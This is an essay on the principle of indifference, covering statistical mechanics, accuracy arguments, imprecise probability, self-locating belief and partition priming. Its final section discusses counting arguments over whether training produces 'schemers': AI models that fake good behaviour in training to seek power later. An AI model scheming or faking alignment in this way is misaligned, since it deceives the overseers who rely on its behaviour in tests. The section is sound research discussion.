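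The mistake arises because the laws of motion work equally well backwards, as Loschmidt had pointed out. Reversing every velocity in the cup doesn't change how the ice cube looks or the phase volume of its microstates. So the share of microstates in which the ice was more melted five minutes ago equals the share in which it will be more melted five minutes from now, which is nearly all of them.

A model that Paul and Tatiana Ehrenfest devised in 1907 shows the same thing with small numbers. At each step, one of the 100 molecules in the toy gas, picked at random, moves to the other side. Suppose 70 are now on the left. A molecule on the left moves next with probability 0.7, so the next count is 69 with probability 0.7 and 71 with probability 0.3. For the previous count, equal weights on all arrangements give 69 a probability of

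[P(69) × 0.31] ÷ P(70) = 0.7,

where P(69) and P(70) are the equal-weight probabilities of those counts. We would conclude that the gas had probably been more evenly spread a step earlier. But if we know that all 100 molecules were on the left 46 steps ago, the previous count was 71 with a probability of about 0.7.

Evidence such as a memory of taking a larger cube out of the freezer doesn't help us avoid the false conclusion about the ice, because a memory is a physical state of a brain and the same reasoning applies to it. Meacham explains that, by these weights, a memory is much more likely to have formed by chance out of disordered matter than to be an accurate record of an orderly past. The same is true of photographs, books and fossils.

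Anyone who accepted this conclusion would undermine their own reasons for it. Our evidence for statistical mechanics comes from records of past experiments, and if the conclusion were true, those records would probably be false too. As with Carnap's equal weights on sequences, weights that seem neutral would prevent us from learning from experience.

### The Past Hypothesis

The usual solution is to assume that the universe began in a particular macrostate of very low entropy. The philosopher David Albert named this assumption the Past Hypothesis in 2000. We then give equal weights only to the microstates of that first macrostate, and rule out any later microstate that could not have developed from one of them. The half-melted ice cube is then far more likely to have come from a larger one, made in a freezer that ran on energy from the sun, than from a chance fluctuation in lukewarm water.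 Predictions about the future barely change.

Astronomy seems to support such a beginning. The oldest light we can observe shows that matter was spread very evenly through the early universe. Physicists generally regard an even spread of matter on this scale as low in entropy, because gravity pulls matter together into stars and black holes, though in a box of gas an even spread would mean high entropy. Roger Penrose estimated that such a beginning occupies about one part in 10^(10¹²³) of the universe's phase volume.

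That number is also why the Past Hypothesis cannot be an ordinary hypothesis. Equal weights over all possible beginnings would make it almost certainly false, and astronomical observations could not change that, because the weights make it more likely that the observations are misleading. Meacham concludes that the hypothesis needs a special status, such as being a law of nature. Some philosophers regard laws as the simplest and most informative summary of what happens, and they can add the hypothesis to that summary. Someone who bases the probabilities on indifference can count the Past Hypothesis as a law and spread belief evenly over only the possibilities that the laws allow.

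The second option is uncomfortable for a defender of indifference because it gives nearly all possible beginnings no weight. We exclude them because our other beliefs about the past would otherwise collapse, not because they are less symmetrical or because evidence independent of the hypothesis rules them out. That is a good reason, but it means that ignorance of the microstate does not by itself justify equal weights over everything the laws of motion permit.

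Typicality needs the same restriction. The sun is much hotter than the space around it, so the universe is not in equilibrium, and its microstate is unlike most microstates of the same energy. Lebowitz and Goldstein accept this and claim only that the universe began in a typical microstate of its special first macrostate. The behavior of most microstates in that macrostate can then explain why entropy rises after the beginning, but not why it started so low. The philosopher Huw Price has argued that the low starting point is what physicists most need to explain. Craig Callender has replied that explanation has to stop somewhere, and that the first state of the universe is a reasonable place to stop.

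Other critics doubt that the Past Hypothesis works. In 2006 John Earman called it "not even false", arguing that nobody has a well-defined Boltzmann entropy for the whole universe under general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity. His argument is a serious objection to treating the hypothesis as an exact law, but astronomers can describe the early universe well enough to say that it was very different from a universe of cold, scattered matter or of black holes.

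Eric Winsberg raised a problem about small systems in 2004. A cup of ice water becomes roughly isolated more than 13 billion years after the universe began. Even if the universe started in a typical microstate of its first macrostate, it does not follow that the cup, when someone sets it down, is in a typical microstate for half-melted ice. It is atypical in one respect, because most such microstates come from lukewarm water and this one does not. We have to assume that this unusual history makes no difference to what the ice does next. Experience strongly supports the assumption, but nobody has derived it from the Past Hypothesis for a real cup of water.

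## Should ignorance mean equal belief? (1989–2026)

Physicists have learned from experience which equal weights to trust for ice water and gases, but the principle of indifference is supposed to guide people who have no such experience. By 1989, when van Fraassen published his cube example, many philosophers thought that conflicting partitions had refuted the principle. Since then, some have defended it with new arguments, while others have looked for a way to represent ignorance without equal credences.

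### White on matching evidence

In a 2010 paper, *Evidential Symmetry and Mushy Credence*, the philosopher Roger White called two claims evidentially symmetric if a person's evidence supports neither more than the other. He argued that such claims deserve equal credences. Suppose a prize is behind one of two doors. Someone has no evidence about which door hides it but is more confident that it is behind the left one. The extra confidence is unreasonable because no evidence supports it.

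This argument rules out favouring either door. But it requires equal credences only if the person must have a precise credence for each door, since someone who declines to compare the doors also favours neither.

White also argued that the principle does not cause the conflict between partitions. An example from Keynes illustrates White's argument. A man comes from France, Ireland or Great Britain, and we know nothing else about him. Our evidence seems to support France and Ireland equally. It also seems to support France and the British Isles equally, because he must come from one or the other. It should then support Ireland and the British Isles equally. But the British Isles include both Ireland and Great Britain, so the evidence must support them more than Ireland alone. This contradiction arises before anyone assigns a credence. White concluded that at least one of the judgements about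 the evidence is false, and that we can keep the principle.

His argument requires equal support to carry over from one comparison to the next. It may not if "supports neither more" can also mean that the evidence gives no basis for a comparison. Even if White is right, the principle does not identify the false judgement, so we still don't know whether to give France 1/3 or 1/2.

### Keeping the worst error small

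Richard Pettigrew, a philosopher at Bristol, gave a different reason for equal credences. In *Précis of Accuracy and the Laws of Credence* (2018), he explains that the argument starts from the idea that more accurate credences are better. Perfect credences would be 1 for every truth and 0 for every falsehood, and he measures inaccuracy by the squared distance from these values. He then adds a decision rule, Maximin, which ranks options by their worst possible result.

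Suppose exactly one of three cases is true. Someone with credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 is most inaccurate if the third case is true, with an inaccuracy of 0.5² + 0.3² + (1 − 0.2)², or 0.98.

| Credences | Inaccuracy if case 1 is true | If case 2 is true | If case 3 is true | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 0.5, 0.3, 0.2 | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 0.5, 0.25, 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.88 |

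Equal credences give the lowest possible figure in the last column. If case i is true, the inaccuracy is the sum of the squared credences plus 1 − 2pᵢ. When three credences add up to 1, the sum of their squares is at least 1/3 and the smallest of them is at most 1/3. The worst inaccuracy is therefore at least 1/3 + 1 − 2/3 = 2/3, and only equal credences reach that minimum. Pettigrew's (2022) score in *Accuracy-First Epistemology Without Additivity* also counts claims such as "case 1 is false". With three cases, this doubles every figure in the table, so the comparison is unchanged.

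The weakest premise is Maximin, which Pettigrew himself calls "an extreme sort of risk aversion". In his example, someone who follows it turns down a bet that pays a billion pounds if the sun rises tomorrow and costs one pound if it doesn't.

We cannot replace Maximin by choosing the credences with the lowest expected inaccuracy, because calculating an expectation requires the credences we are trying to choose. But other rules also work without starting credences. The Hurwicz criterion, for example, uses a weighted average of the best and worst results. If both have the same weight, credences of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25 have an average inaccuracy of 0.625, which is better than the 0.667 for equal credences. Any of the three cases can have the 0.5, so three people could follow this rule and favour three different cases. With three cases, equal credences come out best only if the worst result has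 at least two-thirds of the weight.

The argument also depends on how the possibilities are partitioned. In *Epistemic Risk and the Demands of Rationality*, Pettigrew (2021) describes his six-year-old godson, who knew little more than the names of the three candidates in the 2020 US presidential election, Joe Biden, Donald Trump and Jo Jorgensen. The boy could give each candidate a credence of 1/3. He could also give 1/2 to Biden winning and 1/2 to Biden losing, then split the second half equally between Trump and Jorgensen.

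Minimizing the worst possible inaccuracy cannot settle this, because the result depends on which possibilities the boy lists. If he lists three possible winners, equal credences have a worst inaccuracy of 0.67, and giving Joe 1/2 raises it to 0.88. If he lists only "Joe wins" and "Joe loses", credences of 1/2 each have a worst inaccuracy of 0.50, and giving Joe 1/3 raises it to 0.89. In 2016 Pettigrew argued that someone like his godson should use the finest partition his concepts allow, but he now rejects that argument. He thinks many attitudes to risk are reasonable, and therefore many starting credences are too.

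The finest partition has another drawback. Myrvold (2017), in *Learning is a Risky Business*, objects that the credences Pettigrew had recommended make it impossible to learn from experience. For ten draws from an urn of black and white balls, the finest partition consists of the 1,024 possible sequences, and equal weights on sequences prevented learning in Carnap's example.

### One value for everything unknown

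The philosopher of science John Norton considers the principle of indifference almost a platitude. In *Ignorance and Indifference* (2008), he blames the contradictions on the assumption that ignorance must be represented by probabilities.

For the conflict over wine and water, he chooses a glass in which the ratio of water to wine has the same range as the ratio of wine to water. No feature of one ratio can then make it the right one to spread belief over, because the other ratio has the same feature.

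An even spread over the logarithm treats both ratios alike. But the less we know, the more symmetries a distribution has to satisfy, and Norton shows that these soon conflict. Suppose we know only that x lies between 0 and 1. We could describe it equally well by 1 − x or by 1 − √(2x − x²), since making either change twice brings back the original x. The first change leaves 0.5 in place and swaps the numbers on either side of it, so half the probability must lie below 0.5. The second does the same around 0.293, so half the probability must lie below 0.293. That leaves no probability between 0.293 and 0.5, and Norton proves that the two requirements together make the probability zero everywhere.

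Norton's other requirement concerns negation. He imagines waiting for a coded message about "land" and "sea", with two possible code books. Each number means one thing in the first book and its negation in the second, so the number for "sea" in one means "not sea" in the other. Norton argues that if we know nothing about land or sea, switching books should not change how strongly we believe the message a given number stands for. We should therefore believe "sea" and "not sea" equally, and also "land and sea" and "not both land and sea".

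Probabilities cannot meet this requirement. "Land and sea", "land but not sea", "sea but not land" and "neither" would each need a probability of 1/2 to be as probable as its negation. But exactly one of the four is true, so their probabilities must add up to 1, not 2. Norton instead gives every claim that logic does not settle the same value, which stands for ignorance.

The weakest step is to treat every claim as interchangeable with its negation. "Land and sea" is true in only one of the four situations, while its negation is true in the other three, and we know this however little else we know. Norton considers a claim and its negation interchangeable as long as both books cover the same messages and switching twice restores the original meanings.

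Benjamin Eva objects that the single value leads to foolish bets. His *Principles of Indifference* discusses a version of van Fraassen's factory in which someone with Norton's state of belief is equally confident that a cube's face measures between 1 and 2 square feet and that it measures between 1 and 4. Eva assumes that people who are equally confident in two claims should not pay to exchange a bet on one for the same bet on the other. This person would then not pay even a cent to exchange a million-dollar bet on the narrow range for one on the wide range, although the wide bet wins whenever the narrow one does and can also win when the narrow one loses. Norton could deny that his values are a guide to betting, but someone who had to choose a bet would then need another rule.

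### A range of probabilities

Another approach keeps the rules of probability but represents a person's beliefs by a set of credence functions instead of one. In a 1996 book, the philosopher Mark Kaplan discussed an urn of black and white balls in unknown proportions. He held that for someone with no evidence, the set should include every probability from 0 to 1 that the next ball is black.

That range is the same for black, white, and any other claim we know nothing about, so it resembles Norton's single value. Norton objects that swapping every claim with its negation turns the functions in the set into functions that no longer obey the rules of probability. *The Bayesian Who Knew Too Much* (Benétreau-Dupin, 2014) defends sets of probabilities in reply, and argues that Norton should change or drop the requirement about negation.

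The widest range, from 0 to 1, makes learning impossible. In an example by Susanna Rinard that Eva discusses, an urn holds either only green marbles or a mixture in which one in ten is green. Drawing a green marble should make us more confident that they are all green. If the probability of an all-green urn was p, it becomes 10p/(1 + 9p), so 0.5 rises to 0.91 and 0.01 rises to 0.09. Every value between 0 and 1 rises, but the new values still fill the whole range. However many green marbles we draw, some starting values are low enough to remain close to 0.

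Narrower ranges do allow learning. A range from 0.1 to 0.9 becomes 0.53 to 0.99 after one green marble. But a person who knows nothing has no reason to stop at 0.1, and the same range cannot apply to every partition. With twenty cases, credences of at least 0.1 each would add up to at least 2 rather than 1.

Ranges can also widen in response to evidence, which philosophers call dilation. White illustrated this with a fair coin and a claim we know nothing about. Somebody who knows whether the claim is true writes it on one side of the coin and its negation on the other, putting whichever is true on the heads side. Paint hides which side is heads. The coin is tossed and lands with the claim facing up, so it has landed heads if and only if the claim is true. Our credence in heads was 1/2 before the toss, but it must now match our credence in the claim. If that still ranges from 0 to 1, so does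 our credence in heads. The same would have happened with the negation facing up, so we could have predicted before the toss that our credence in heads would widen. Someone who started with a credence of 1/2 in the claim would keep a credence of 1/2 in heads.

Eva and Stern (2022), in *Comparative Opinion Loss*, reply that many other theories of rational belief also allow people to lose opinions as they gain evidence. Fischer (2025), in *Time-Slice Bayesianism as a Potential Solution to the Problem of Dilation*, proposes that beliefs should depend on a person's total evidence and a fundamental set of starting credences, not on what the person believed a moment ago, which makes dilation seem much less strange. But neither reply helps with the green marbles, because the widest range stays as wide when we consider all the evidence at once.

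Some arguments for probability ranges start from symmetry. *Symmetry, Invariance, and Imprecise Probability* (*Mind*, 2025) criticises these arguments by considering regions of a sphere so irregular that they have no definite area. A natural requirement is that rotating the sphere should not change which of two regions is more probable. This requirement gives some support to ranges, but it conflicts with ordinary judgements about probability, so the paper questions applying such symmetries to these regions.

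### Two colours or ten

Wilcox (2019), in *An Argument for the Principle of Indifference*, defends equal credences against the widest range with an example of two urns. Every ball in one urn is either black or white, and every ball in the other has one of ten colours, including black. We know nothing about the proportions. If drawing a black ball wins a million dollars, he expects us to choose the two-colour urn. Equal credences explain this choice because they give black a probability of 1/2 in that urn and 1/10 in the other. The widest range gives black the range from 0 to 1 in both urns, so it provides no reason to prefer either.

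Wilcox applies the principle only to finite lists of cases with a "uniquely correct partition". This excludes objects, such as Keynes's book, whose possible colours nobody has listed.

The example is better evidence against the widest range than for equal credences. Credences in black of 0.6 for the two-colour urn and 0.2 for the ten-colour urn would lead to the same choice. To get to equal credences, Wilcox relies on the intuition that we should take the same attitude to every colour when we have the same evidence about each, which is very close to the principle he wants to defend. The preference could also come from experience, because containers with more colours usually hold a smaller share of each. He stipulates that we have no evidence about the proportions, but our intuitions may not follow the stipulation.

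### Declining to compare

Eva proposes a weaker principle that uses comparisons, such as being more confident in one claim than in another, instead of numbers. He first considers a version that requires equal confidence in all the cases of any partition. This version is consistent, but it leads to Norton's single value and so to the foolish bets. He therefore prefers a version in which people without evidence should not compare the cases at all.

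This avoids the contradiction about the man's nationality. We can decline to compare France with either Ireland or the British Isles, and still be more confident that he is from the British Isles than that he is from Ireland. Eva proves that, given a mild condition on how we compare negations, the principle allows only one state of belief for a person with no evidence. That person is more confident in one claim than in a second only if the second logically implies the first.

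The principle has implausible consequences. Suppose a prize is behind one of a thousand doors. "Behind door 1" and "behind one of the other 999" form a partition, so under the principle, someone with no evidence about who placed the prize, or how, is not allowed to be more confident that it is behind one of the 999 than that it is behind door 1. The principle also gives no reason to favour Wilcox's two-colour urn, because drawing a black ball from one urn does not logically imply drawing one from the other.

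Eva thinks his approach handles learning better than ranges do. He assumes that, before the draw, "the marbles are all green and I draw a green one" is more plausible than "one in ten is green and I draw a green one". After a green marble is drawn, the all-green urn is therefore more plausible than the one-in-ten urn. He claims that adding the same assumption to the widest range would not help.

This claim seems mistaken. If p is the starting probability of the all-green urn, the assumption requires p to be greater than (1 − p)/10, so p must be above 1/11. After one green marble, the range from 1/11 to 1 becomes 1/2 to 1. Both approaches therefore allow learning once we exclude very low starting probabilities, and ignorance gives no reason to exclude them.

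Some still defend declining to compare how likely two outcomes are. In *Should you go with your best guess?*, DiGiovanni (2025) argues that we should not always rely on a precise best guess, and should sometimes treat it as indeterminate which outcome is more likely.

### A fair coin and an unknown machine

Equal credences do not show whether someone knows that a process is symmetrical or knows nothing about it. Suppose we know that a coin is evenly weighted and spins fast when tossed. We also have a machine, and we know only that it prints H or T whenever we press a button. The principle of indifference gives a probability of 1/2 to heads on the coin and to H on the machine.

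Norton distinguishes indifference, which is a lack of reasons, from physical symmetry, where every fact that favours one outcome has a counterpart that favours each of the others. He considers physical symmetry the more reliable guide to the probabilities of dice and darts. In *Should We Respond to Evil With Indifference?* (2005), Weatherson complains that people who adopt a principle of indifference normally confuse risk with uncertainty. In the usual terminology, we face risk when we know the probabilities and uncertainty when we do not.

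The difference matters when we ask about more than one result. For the machine, the figures below use Laplace's assumption that all possible chances of H are equally probable.

| Prediction | Coin known to be fair | Unknown machine |
|---|---|---|
| H on the next trial | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| H on both of the next two trials | 0.250 | 0.333 |
| H on the next trial, after ten H's in a row | 0.500 | 0.917 |
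| Between 469 and 531 H's in 1,000 trials | 0.954 | 0.063 |

What we know about the process supports only the figures for the coin. Someone who knew nothing about the machine could just as well have started from another distribution of chances, which would usually change all the machine's figures except the first.

In 1961 the American economist Daniel Ellsberg pointed out that many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 red and 50 black balls than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins. A single credence for each colour cannot explain this, because a credence below 1/2 in red from the unknown urn means a credence above 1/2 in black, which would make the unknown urn the better bet when black wins. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether the preference is rational, but it fits the view that a credence of 1/2 doesn't fully describe the evidence behind it.

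The same applies to the toy gas of 100 molecules. A credence of 1/2 that any given molecule is on the left does not justify predicting a nearly even spread, because we would have the same credence if we were certain that all 100 were on the same side but did not know which. We also need to know that the molecules move independently and have had time to spread out.

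## Equal weights over unobserved states outside physics (2003–2026)

Psychologists have found that people's probability estimates tend towards equal values for whatever cases a question suggests. Philosophers have defended assigning equal probabilities when someone does not know which of several identical people they are. Researchers in artificial intelligence have counted possibilities in a similar way to predict what goals trained computer systems will have. In each case, the answer depends on what counts as one possibility.

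### The hottest day of the week

Fox and Rottenstreich (2003), in *Partition Priming in Judgment Under Uncertainty*, compared two ways of asking how likely it is that Sunday will be the hottest day of next week. Asking whether Sunday will be hotter than any other day suggests two cases (it will or it won't), so an equal share is 1/2. Asking whether the hottest day will be Sunday suggests seven cases, one for each day, so an equal share is 1/7. Both questions are about the same event, but Fox and Rottenstreich found that the wording pulled people's answers towards the corresponding share.

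The hidden state here is next week's weather, and the way weather develops supports treating the seven days as about equally likely to be the hottest. Each day's temperature tends to resemble the previous day's, so the hottest day falls at one end of the week slightly more often than in the middle. Sunday is either the first or the last day of the week, so its probability is slightly above 1/7.

The same bias affects professional forecasts. Decision analysts often ask an expert to assign probabilities to a list of events, and they have considerable freedom in drawing up the list. Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that the assessments lean towards equal probabilities. They suggest that people typically start from equal probabilities and adjust too little for what they know.

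A simple model makes the judgment a weighted average of the equal share and the probability that the person's evidence supports. Suppose each has a weight of one half, and the evidence supports 1/7 for Sunday. The answer is then 0.32 when the question suggests two cases and 0.14 when it suggests seven. If we asked the two-case question about every day of the week, the seven answers would add up to 2.25 instead of 1.

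Knowledge reduces this effect but does not remove it. Suppose an expert's evidence supports a probability of 0.2 that a product's sales will exceed 2 million. If this is one of three categories on the analyst's list, the same model gives an expert estimate of 0.27. If the analyst splits that category into two equally likely parts, the expert's probabilities for the two parts add up to 0.35, even though nobody has learned anything about sales.

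Ding and Feldman (2025), in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, repeated the 2003 experiments with 603 Americans recruited online. The replication mostly succeeded by the criteria they had set in advance. The wording changed people's answers in several of the original scenarios, but by less than in 2003. FORRT, a project that keeps records of replications, lists the outcome as mixed.

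*Partition priming in judgments of imprecise probabilities* reports two studies in which the probability ranges given by people without special training also depended on the partition. A range could in principle avoid this problem if it were wide enough to include the equal share under either wording.

These experiments describe how people judge, so they cannot establish whether equal shares are reasonable. But they weaken arguments that rely on intuition to justify equal credences, since a particular division can seem natural just because of how someone phrased the question.

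### Which of two identical people?

A person can know all the relevant facts about the world and still not know where they are in it. Elga (2004), in *Defeating Dr. Evil with self-locating belief*, imagines Dr. Evil, a villain in a moon base who is about to destroy the Earth. Dr. Evil learns from a message he knows to be true that someone has made a duplicate of him, with the same memories and experiences, and put the duplicate in a replica of the base. The duplicate is reading the same message and must surrender or be tortured. Elga argues that Dr. Evil should assign a credence of 1/2 to being the duplicate, and should therefore surrender.

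Elga's principle applies to people in the same possible world whose experiences are indistinguishable. Someone who knows they are one of several such people should give equal credence to being each of them. The principle also covers one person at different times, such as a man locked in the boot of a car who wakes at one o'clock and again at two, with no memory of the first waking. It does not require anyone to take seriously the possibility of being a brain in a vat, unless they think the world contains brains in vats with experiences like theirs.

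This principle is much narrower than the one that caused trouble with chords and cubes, because it fixes the partition by counting each person at each time as one case. Other partitions would give very different answers. Suppose Dr. Evil had prepared for the message by installing 998 brains in vats in his base, each with experiences identical to his own. With the duplicate and Dr. Evil himself, there would be 1,000 candidates, so his credence in being the duplicate would fall to 1/1,000. If he instead divided his credence equally between his base and the duplicate's location, it would stay at 1/2. Elga accepts counting individuals but admits he is uncomfortable that the fate of the Earth could depend on a "brain race".

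To justify equal credences, Elga adds a coin toss. A man called Al goes to sleep knowing that researchers will toss a coin with a 10% chance of heads and will duplicate him whatever the result. Let p be his credence, when he wakes, that he is Al and not the duplicate. The toss does not affect the duplication, so his credences should be as follows.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| He is Al | 0.1p | 0.9p |
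| He is the duplicate | 0.1(1 − p) | 0.9(1 − p) |

Now suppose the researchers let only one of the two wake up: Al after heads, or the duplicate after tails. Whoever wakes knows that only the top left and bottom right cells remain possible. His credence in heads should therefore be

0.1p/[0.1p + 0.9(1 − p)].

Elga argues that Al's credence in heads should still be 0.1, because waking up gives him no information about the coin. The formula gives 0.1 only if p is 1/2. If Al leaned towards trusting his memories and set p at 0.8, his credence would be 0.31.

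Azhar, Guth and Namjoo (2021) object that this argument is circular, because the claim about waking up is justified only if we already assume indifference. The formula supports their objection, since keeping the credence in heads at 0.1 amounts to setting p at 1/2. Elga separately defends the claim on the grounds that someone was going to wake with exactly these memories however the coin landed, so having them seems to be no evidence about the toss. But this assumes that Al and the duplicate were equally good candidates for being the person who is now awake, which is what the argument is supposed to prove.

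In *Monty Hall saves Dr. Evil*, Marcoci (2018) claims that Elga's argument depends on the kind of reasoning that misleads many people in the Monty Hall problem. In that problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and the host, who knows where the prize is, opens another door that hides nothing. Switching to the remaining door wins two times in three, but many people see no reason to switch.

Frequencies can support Elga only if we have already decided to treat the people who wake as interchangeable. If the researchers ran the last experiment 1,000 times, about 100 of the people who woke would be originals and 900 would be duplicates, so a credence of 0.1 in heads would match the results among them. However, no process picks Al at random from this group. A die has a mechanism that can make its six faces come up equally often, but nothing assigns a person to one of two bodies.

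### Weatherson's reply

Weatherson agrees that Al has no more reason to think he is the original than the duplicate, but denies that this requires a credence of 1/2 in each. Al could treat the two alike by giving both the same range of probabilities, such as 0.2 to 0.8. Weatherson classes the coin toss as a case of risk and Al's identity as one of uncertainty.

On this view, Al's credence in heads need not stay at 0.1 after he wakes. If p ranges from 0.2 to 0.8, the formula gives a range from 0.03 to 0.31. Weatherson compares this to a case in which a gambler rolls a fair die and bets on the horse with the number rolled in a race with six runners. A neighbour who knows nothing about the horses hears the gambler celebrating a win. As with White's painted coin, the neighbour's probability that the die landed on two must match the probability that horse 2 won, however vague that is. White took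 this kind of result as an objection to ranges, but Weatherson accepts it.

Weatherson also looks for cases in which Elga's principle fails. In one, Dr. Evil has made infinitely many duplicates of a woman called Morgan and given each person a hidden serial number. Equal credences require a probability of zero for every number, although she certainly has one of them. He has also made everyone immortal and wipes their memories every fifty years, so each person has a second hidden number, the count of wipes so far. If Morgan learns that her serial number is 57, she becomes certain that her count is larger, because only 58 of the infinitely many possible counts are 57 or less. If she learns instead that her count is 68, she becomes certain that her serial number is larger. She can therefore predict that learning either number will make her certain that the other is larger. This isn't strictly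 inconsistent, but Weatherson finds it less plausible than giving up the principle.

Even with finitely many people, experiences may not divide neatly into classes. Weatherson describes 1,000 duplicates in a ring of rooms whose colours change gradually from green through blue, red and yellow and back to green. If nobody can distinguish neighbouring rooms, equal credence for each pair of neighbours implies equal credence for all 1,000, so a woman looking at green walls should think it just as likely that her room is red. Weatherson does not regard this as a serious problem, because Elga could require equal credence only when two experiences are indistinguishable from exactly the same others, which separates the rooms.

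The infinite case is a bigger problem for Elga than the coloured rooms, but it is far from anything we might encounter. The weakest part of his argument is the step about waking up, which arises with just one duplicate. Weatherson's alternative avoids that step but gives Dr. Evil little help in deciding whether to surrender.

Adlam (2024) goes further in *Against Self-Location*. She argues that no way of assigning such credences is rationally compelling, partly for reasons related to Bertrand's paradox, and that in practice they only express a person's goals. If she is right, this could undermine some arguments that rely on counting observers to draw conclusions about multiverses or about whether we live in a computer simulation.

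### Counting the goals of trained networks

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers, its parameters. Researchers train it by gradient descent, which changes the parameters in small steps to improve the network's score on a set of tasks. They can read every parameter but often cannot tell what goal, if any, the trained network pursues. Many different goals could produce the same high score.

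In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith uses "schemer" for a model that performs well in training to gain power later, for the sake of some long-term goal. Other models that score well need fairly specific goals, such as the one the training rewards, something closely correlated with it, or the reward itself. A schemer could have almost any long-term goal. There are therefore more possible schemers, and according to what Carlsmith calls the strict counting argument, training will probably produce a schemer.

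Carlsmith doubts that step. He compares it to guessing where someone went to dinner. In a town with ten Chinese restaurants, one Mexican and one Thai, equal weight on restaurants makes the probability of a Chinese meal 5/6, while equal weight on cuisines makes it 1/3. Similarly, equal weight on individual models could give schemers nearly all the probability, while equal weight on Carlsmith's four kinds of model gives them only 1/4.

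He also points out that training can quickly outweigh a count. Suppose 2¹⁰⁰ goals led to scheming for every one that did not. If each training step can halve the range of remaining goals, 100 steps would offset that ratio, and a large training run may take more than a million. Carlsmith relies on a looser version, the hazy counting argument. He argues that because a model could become a schemer in many ways, we should take the possibility seriously unless we have reason to think training avoids it.

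Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, reply that the same reasoning leads to a false conclusion. In their example, a network learns to add pairs of four-digit numbers from 992 of the 100 million possible problems. If all the functions that fit those 992 problems were equally probable, the network would have a 1 in 19,999 chance of getting any new problem right, because there are 19,999 possible sums. The no-free-lunch theorem implies this result, but real networks learn to solve new problems.

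Networks can fit their training examples and still fail on new ones. Belrose and Pope cite experiments by the computer scientist Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained networks to do well on the training examples and badly on others. These networks scored below 53% on new examples, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training led to a nearby set of parameters that scored 98.5%, so gradient descent is not equally likely to find every function that fits. Belrose and Pope conclude that counting gives no reason to expect schemers, and they put the probability that scheming emerges spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less.

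In the discussion that followed, the researcher Evan Hubinger argued for counting parameter settings instead of functions. If a network had ten on-off parameters, a simple rule that fixed three of them would have 128 settings, while a complicated rule that fixed eight would have only 4. Counting settings therefore favours simple rules, which helps to explain why networks can add numbers they have not seen. But training does not draw settings evenly either. It moves step by step from a starting point, so a result's probability depends on how many starting points lead to it, as it did for the packings of discs.

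The researcher Steven Byrnes raised a stronger objection to the comparison with addition. A network that has only memorized its examples fails when tested on new problems, but a capable schemer solves them because doing so serves its goal. Networks' success on new problems is therefore weak evidence against scheming. Byrnes grants that counting shows almost nothing about systems that cannot yet plan in this way. He also accepts that deception takes extra computation, which could lead training to favour honest models. Carlsmith regards this extra computation as a key source of hope.

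By 2025 much of the debate had moved from counting goals to inductive biases, the tendencies that make training favour some solutions over others that fit the data equally well. *You Are What You Eat* (2025) argues that these tendencies could favour a simpler but harmful solution even when the intended behaviour is the only one that fits the data perfectly. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers how a model might come to fake good behaviour to serve long-term goals, and rates this path "very unlikely to plausible", depending on the inductive biases and on how people use the model.

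*Counting Arguments in AI Safety*, a post from May 2026, applies Bertrand's paradox to goals and concludes that a "random" goal means nothing until we specify how training selects it. A commenter answered that friendly goals would be rare in almost any space of goals we might choose. The post's author replied that very few of the possible genomes that would produce something as intelligent as a mouse would also produce legs, but legs are not hard to get if the selection process favours them. This is a good reply to anyone who treats the count as a probability, though it gives no reason to think that training favours friendly goals.

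*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) doubts that training will produce extremely harmful goals. It argues that the known cases of networks learning the wrong goal mostly involve simple systems, and that training on a wide range of material leaves less room for such errors. To illustrate, Thorstad asked the language model GPT-4o whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up a cure for cancer, and it refused. The refusal is weak evidence about scheming, because a schemer would also refuse.

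Experiments can show which goals training favours when the goals lead to different behaviour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a program trained to collect a coin in a video game. The coin was always in the same place during training, so "get the coin" and "go to that place" earned the same score. When researchers moved the coin, the program ignored it and went to the old location. According to a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, moving the coin in a couple of per cent of the training games was enough to correct this. Moving the coin would not expose a schemer, which would collect it wherever it was for as long as that helped it pass the test.
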